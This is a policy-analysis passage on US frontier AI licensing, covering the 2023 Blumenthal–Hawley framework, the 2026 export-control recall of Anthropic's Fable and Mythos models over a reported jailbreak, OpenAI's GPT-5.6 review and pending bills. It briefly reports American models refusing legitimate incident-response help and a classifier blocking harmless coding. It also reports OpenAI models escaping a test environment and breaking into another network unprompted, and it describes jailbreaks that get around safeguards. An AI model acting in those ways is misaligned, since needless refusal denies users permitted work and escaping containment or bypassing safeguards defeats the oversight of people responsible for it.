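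The subcommittee met again on September 12, a few days after Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive" step. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, thought that companies should not release frontier models before they were safe, but stressed that no single country or company controls a chokepoint for AI. Foreign developers limit any national license in the same way. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, described audits, assessments and certifications as "half-measures" that let lawmakers feel they have done enough. He argued that Congress tends to skip the question of whether a particular system should exist at all. Officials can act on that question only if they have the power to refuse a license.

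### The framework's provisions

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office sets out five groups of recommendations for a future law, beginning with licensing.

The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or if their models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's focus on a model's power with Montgomery's focus on its use. This made the requirement broad, since a facial recognition system can be far simpler than GPT-4.

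To hold a license under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. These conditions concern how the company works, and the framework does not require a particular model to pass its tests. A company might run an excellent testing program, find a serious danger and release the model anyway, and it is unclear whether the company would lose its license.

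The oversight body could audit license applicants and work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. It would report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses, and it would run a public database of models and incidents. The body could presumably refuse a license, but the senators did not mention the power to withdraw one, which Altman and Graham had both emphasized in May.

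The framework would subject the agency's staff to "strong conflict of interest rules" intended to limit capture and movement between the agency and industry, which partly answered Hawley's objection. It does not specify the rules or explain how the agency would attract people who understand frontier models without hiring them from the companies it oversees.

The framework would let both the oversight body and private citizens take action against companies whose AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. In May, Hawley had offered lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, but the framework includes both. It leaves open whether a company could use its license as a defense in court.

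The framework called for export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. A US license cannot bind a Chinese developer, so these controls were the framework's main means of slowing developers outside the licensing system. The framework did not address how the controls would apply to open models, whose published weights are available in China too.

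The remaining provisions deal with transparency and consumers. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI and to have a human review important decisions about them. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI for children.

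### What the framework left undefined

The framework was an outline, so gaps were to be expected, but several of them would determine how a licensing authority behaves.

The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would require licensing, but no test for deciding which later models were comparable. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the licensing plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) but wrote that a bill would need specific criteria. It recommended adjusting the thresholds as algorithms became more efficient and creating a fast route to exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand or detecting fraud.

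The framework also set no standard of proof. Officials would reject doubtful cases if developers had to show that a model was safe, but would approve most of them if they themselves had to show that it was dangerous. The witnesses had proposed different standards, with Marcus weighing benefits against harms and Amodei requiring a passing score on a set of tests. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license anyone.

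The senators set no deadline for a decision and did not specify what would happen if the body failed to reach one. A company could wait indefinitely, which would amount to a refusal for a model with a useful life of about a year. They also described no way to appeal a refusal.

These gaps make it hard to tell how much judgment the framework would have taken away from developers. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI spent more than six months after training GPT-4 testing it and deciding what standards it should meet. The framework would have required OpenAI to have a testing program and report serious incidents, and officials could have audited both. But OpenAI might well still have decided whether GPT-4 was safe enough to release. Microsoft could probably still have kept Sydney available, since the framework contains no power of recall. The Center for AI Policy read the plan more strongly,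 as a system for licensing individual models, and a bill could have adopted either reading.

### From the framework to the proposals of 2026

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. Congress never enacted the framework, and a copy collected a year after its publication, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), still lists it as a proposal. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

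OpenAI's position later changed. In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again, alongside Smith and the heads of two other technology companies. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from what he said in 2023. Altman praised the American spirit of innovation and advised the country to keep doing what had worked for so long and avoid a "silly mistake". In 2023 he had proposed a licensing agency but had also mentioned the danger that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. His 2025 message fits that concern much better than it fits the proposal.

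OpenAI set out a new plan in a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organization. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

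In 2023 Altman asked for specific tests that a model must pass before release, independent audits, and an agency that could take a license away. The 2026 blueprint keeps the tests and audits, but a model that does badly can still go on sale. The blueprint also states that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving each release to the company that made the model.

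OpenAI says it withholds the veto because it wants several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper, and because it wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. Altman defended that practice in 2023, telling Coons that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. A licensing authority could allow iterative deployment by approving limited releases, much as Marcus suggested, so this second argument counts against a slow or all-or-nothing license more than against licensing itself.

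Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor has real value, but considers the lack of a hard stop the plan's weakest point for catastrophic risks. Publishing a warning does not prevent a release, and liability afterwards cannot undo a biological attack. The requirement is also weakest when CAISI is busiest, because permission is automatic if it misses the deadline. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead. A House draft implies funding of about $100 million a year, and much of the difficulty would be hiring experts whom the industry can pay more. Blumenthal raised the same problem of expertise in 2023.

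Days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, publishing its own framework along with an essay by Amodei. Khan reports that the company proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Amodei had already made the comparison with aircraft in his 2023 testimony, where he also proposed that models must pass the tests. He suggested then only that a measurement agency oversee the tests, while the 2026 proposal explicitly gives the government the power to stop a release.

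A commercial motive could explain either company's position, since a veto can delay a product but also burden smaller rivals more than the leaders. Anthropic's request for a veto also fits its decision earlier in 2026 to drop its promise to pause on its own. A company that believes stopping alone only helps less careful competitors has good reason to want a rule that makes every company stop.

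## The 2026 US orders that held back Anthropic and OpenAI models

On June 10, 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. Two days later, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Congress had passed no law letting officials block releases, so they used export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods and technology abroad. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it did.

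### From Mythos to a voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026) and gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic still controlled who could use the model, but the announcement worried officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first to raise the alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

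On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to models before release, EY reports. The White House was also drafting an executive order. President Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21, telling reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead in AI, according to PBS. The final order cut the government's time to review a model from the draft's 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

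Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would determine which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" would get the model early. The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, so the wait before a general release could be longer.

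The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order gives officials no power to stop a model that does badly in the tests.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House later cited this clause as a bar on licensing, but it only stops officials from using that section as the legal basis for a license. Section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer who believed that officials were in effect requiring a license therefore could not sue on the basis of Section 3(c).

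### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

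Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards) in Fable. Amazon notified Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. By the next morning, at least five other companies had contacted senior officials too.

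On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, at Trump's direction, to warn him of a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export license. The export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so even an Anthropic engineer in California on a work visa could no longer use the company's own models. The wording didn't bar Americans, but the directive took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it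 switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. According to Axios, when Amodei told Lutnick that the models would have to come offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The letter did not explain the danger, but officials gave their reasons in conversation and through the press. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

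Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic obeyed the directive but said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

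### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a particular item. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). These letters usually cover a few named buyers, but this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

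Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports that may help military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to people of every nationality and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

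Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or counts as leaving it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A model's weights are clearly technology, and Anthropic employees who work with them receive that technology. An ordinary user only sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

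Commerce's best reply is that someone can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a huge number of the original's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this reply because people can also, with great effort, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports still exempt finished programs.

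Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's position at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters don't work. He also noted that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law doesn't already cover it.

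No court had settled the point when Commerce sent the letter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

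On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This sequence makes sense only if officials cared more about who used the models than about the filters. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

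Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. The dispute had been about one jailbreak, but the agreement also covered future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

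In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and significant computing power for the government's research. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

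### GPT-5.6 and the request nobody had to obey

OpenAI had shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6, before the planned launch. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group that the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

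OpenAI placed Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety framework because the model did not produce a complete working attack by itself, though it found bugs in the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Altman wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. Instead, around 20 organizations got it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback on them. The company called the arrangement voluntary and temporary, and wrote that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

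CAISI kept testing while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given the company a green light, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it the next day. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

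The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the company delayed a finished product for 13 days, against its own stated preference, and altered it before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, made the pressure fairly explicit at a House hearing in July. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary path, S&P Global (2026) reported. De facto licensing works because developers had already seen from the directive against Anthropic what those tools could do.

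### Control over customers and an unpublished framework

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the most restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which relies on two people familiar with the matter. It covers Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program, Daybreak, for which the companies had previously chosen their own partners. The White House again described participation as voluntary. The June executive order had described developers and officials selecting partners together, so the report, if accurate, indicates a much larger role for the government.

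Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to make it public, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Adam Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the text was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A smaller company planning a release could not read the rules in advance and would have to approach the officials who apply them.

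### A fast decision that took longer to undo

The government acted much faster than most regulators.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Jassy's warning to the White House until the directive | 1 |
| Release of Fable 5 until the directive | 3 |
| Directive until the partial return of Mythos 5 | 14 |
| Directive until the end of all controls | 18 |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 until general release | 13 |

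If a frontier model has about six months before a successor replaces it, 18 days are a tenth of its useful life. The earlier calculation assumed the same loss for a refusal that officials soon reverse, and that assumption greatly improved the case for a single regulator. Speed is therefore the episode's best argument for a single regulator.

The process would be hard to repeat for every release. A source told Axios that the federal government held scores of meetings and brought in far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally involve. Cabinet secretaries took part, and the president had given the order himself. OpenAI's review overlapped with Anthropic's, and at the start of July nobody could say when other companies' models would clear review.

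One department could impose the ban, but several agency heads approved Anthropic's changes before it ended. Kessler told the House committee that the June 12 letter did not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Bostrom and colleagues' reversed curse applies here, since the most cautious agency sets the release date. The government looked from outside like a single decider, but it was closer to a committee in which each agency had a veto and the president could overrule the result.

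### The standard and the evidence

Officials never published a standard, but an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos had to go through the administration, and that other companies' models did not reach that level. The test apparently concerned the underlying model, while Anthropic's defense concerned what users could get out of Fable with its safeguards in place, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

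The government's view has a reasonable basis. Only Fable's safeguards kept hundreds of millions of people from accessing what Anthropic itself had called a dangerous model. If the safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have done damage within hours, while a wrongful recall would deprive users of the model for some weeks. Anthropic also admitted that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. According to Sacks, the jailbreak that Amazon demonstrated made a cyberweapon usable. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the response by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

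The published evidence about this jailbreak suggests otherwise. Anthropic reran the tests in Amazon's report on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and concluded that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

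These tests are Anthropic's own, and Moussouris saw the report because the company showed it to her. The NSA and CAISI judged the first repairs insufficient, so they presumably saw something that worried them. Kessler insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call. But Commerce has not published that evaluation, which would have had to take place in about a day. Based on the public evidence, the recall of Fable was probably a wrongful refusal, because it took away a model over abilities that people could get elsewhere for free.

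The ban's harms extended beyond the 18 days. Five Democratic senators reported in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the ban. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls. The senators also worried about developers overcorrecting, and described a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American ones kept refusing to help. Fable's new classifier, which rejects more harmless coding requests, is a small example of how satisfying a regulator can make a model less useful.

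The same letter contains a strong argument for government involvement. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. The senators wrote that the government could not be passive about such abilities, but they objected to the way it had acted.

### No clear way to appeal

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could seek relief from the June 12 directive by applying for an export license through Commerce's online portal. But Lutnick had not said what an applicant would need to show. Anthropic could also have sued, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. It negotiated in private instead. OpenAI had no official government decision to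 appeal.

In a June 18 letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence he had, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the export statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

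Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argued that this informal system might be worse than an "FDA for AI". The comparison is more telling because he was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes formal licensing. A licensing agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, hear criticism, allow appeals and base its decisions on specific technical risks. The informal system can also keep a product off the market, but with almost none of these limits.

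### Equal treatment and political retaliation

OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after launch. Some of this difference has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had not yet released its model and accepted a restriction of the kind Anthropic had refused. But Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, which could do what Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to do.

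Many observers suspected that the June order against Anthropic was retaliation. The administration was already fighting the company in court over its refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. His denial has some support because officials held back an OpenAI model within two weeks, and Anthropic's models returned to general use before GPT-5.6 became generally available. This evidence neither proves nor rules out retaliation. Just Security's analysis noted that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

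The objection holds whatever officials intended in June. If every release needs official consent, a president who dislikes a developer can keep its model off the market by delaying, without giving a written reason. He cannot easily do that when many developers decide on their own releases. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican Party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats, or holding up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It also feared secret demands about what models may say. These cases are hypothetical and come from an organization that opposes this administration, but an unpublished framework would make real ones very difficult to detect.

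Developers may change their behavior long before anything so blatant happens. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June events told Axios. A company that needs approval for its next model has good reason to keep quiet about other disagreements with the government, including ones unrelated to safety.

The Center for American Progress still accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Several bills would put some version of this power into law. The five senators asked for notice, deadlines and a chance for companies to present technical evidence. They also wanted criteria that distinguish an isolated jailbreak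 from a capability too dangerous to release and that apply equally to every developer with a comparable model.

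## Licensing and blocking powers in the bills of 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, several bills before Congress would give officials legal power over frontier releases, but only some would create a license. The bills differ most in whether a finished model must wait while officials decide, as it would under a license, or can be released unless they block it.

### Compulsory testing

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers whose systems cross a computing-power threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced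 model without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Under the bill, the department would test a model, partly by trying to jailbreak it as a skilled attacker would, and give the developer a report on the risks. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could then release a model that did badly. The department might still be able to delay a release by continuing to request material, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and provides no way to appeal.

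The program would mainly produce evidence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), up to nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first fits Anderljung and colleagues' advice to learn what developers are doing before requiring licenses.

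### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act relies on a blocking power and would not require developers to get a license for their models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill would license "independent verification organizations," private bodies that would check the largest developers and answer to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

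According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the danger were too close to allow this. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed on a fresh finding.

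Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. The bill would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June, when it received a letter that did not explain the danger or say what would end the ban.

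The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. A model that helped with a thousand separate frauds could do more than $1 billion in damage without meeting this definition.

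According to Trahan's office, the emergency power would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Commerce could not easily repeat its June use of export controls for this kind of danger, although officials might still cite a different one, such as foreign espionage. This protects developers from improvised orders, but if Congress drew the definition too narrowly, officials would have fewer ways to stop a dangerous model than they have now. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the fall. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. In June, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models that fail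 tests.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on December 4 in the AI policy publication Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the revised bill keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place.

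### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve each model before release. They add that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

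The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, falls between a license and a power to block releases. A developer might not need signed approval, but it could not release a model or use it internally until the government had tested it. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would do this testing inside the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

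The SAFE AI Act would also cover development before release. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would act more directly than a release license could on the race that Gan modeled.

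The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the strictest rules. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This combines a license to train with a license to release. The bill would also ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

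*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published in September, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this could ban models already on sale, not just future ones. The bill also bans models with "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive humans. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would decide which AI counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold over time.

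A different reported plan would create an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by US brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could pay salaries closer to what AI companies offer and would not depend on Congress for its budget, which would help with the shortage of expertise that Blumenthal raised in 2023. But there are hundreds of times more brokerage firms than frontier developers. Three or four companies could supply most of an AI body's money and nearly all its experienced staff, so regulatory capture would be a danger from the start unless the federal supervisor could overrule the body's decisions.

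### The bills side by side

The first table shows who would control a release, and the second shows how a decision would work.

| Proposal | Who decides | Models covered | Release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy runs the program, but approves no models | Those above a computing threshold | Not until the developer takes part in testing | The department, with outside assessors where feasible |
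| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Allowed unless the Secretary stops it | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Threshold not reported | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Private verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | Frontier models; threshold not reported | Not until government testing; the Secretary can then block it | Government evaluators inside companies |
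| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Advanced models; threshold not reported | Not until the regulator approves | Private verifiers |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Secretary of a new AI department | "Advanced" AI, as the secretary defines it | Not until the department approves | The department monitors models throughout their life |

| Proposal | Standard and burden of proof | Time limits | Appeal | When the powers start |
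|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No pass mark; the developer must show only that it took part | None for finishing tests | None | Program within 90 days; ends after 7 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk; the Secretary must prove it | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Fast hearing, then federal courts | Main rules within 180 days; company frameworks within a year |
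| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding safety standards; burden not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards; burden not reported | Not reported | Sponsors promise due process; details not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Standard not reported; the developer needs approval | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
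| Ban Superintelligence Act | Rules the department would write; the developer needs approval | Not reported | Not reported | Pause lasts until the rules exist |

The time limits in the July FRONTIER Act favor the developer, because an order lapses and the model becomes available again if the Secretary does nothing. Under a licensing requirement with no deadline for a decision, the model stays unreleased if the authority does nothing.

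### One model under a license

Suppose a developer finishes a model, Heron, that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Its safeguards block requests to turn a flaw into an attack, except when a request is worded in one odd way that nobody has discovered yet. The developer expects to sell Heron for about six months before replacing it. The MONITOR Act would put Heron through roughly four steps.

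A private verifier tests the model first. It may miss the dangerous wording because testers have limited time. It may also report a harmless ability as dangerous, as Commerce probably did with Fable.

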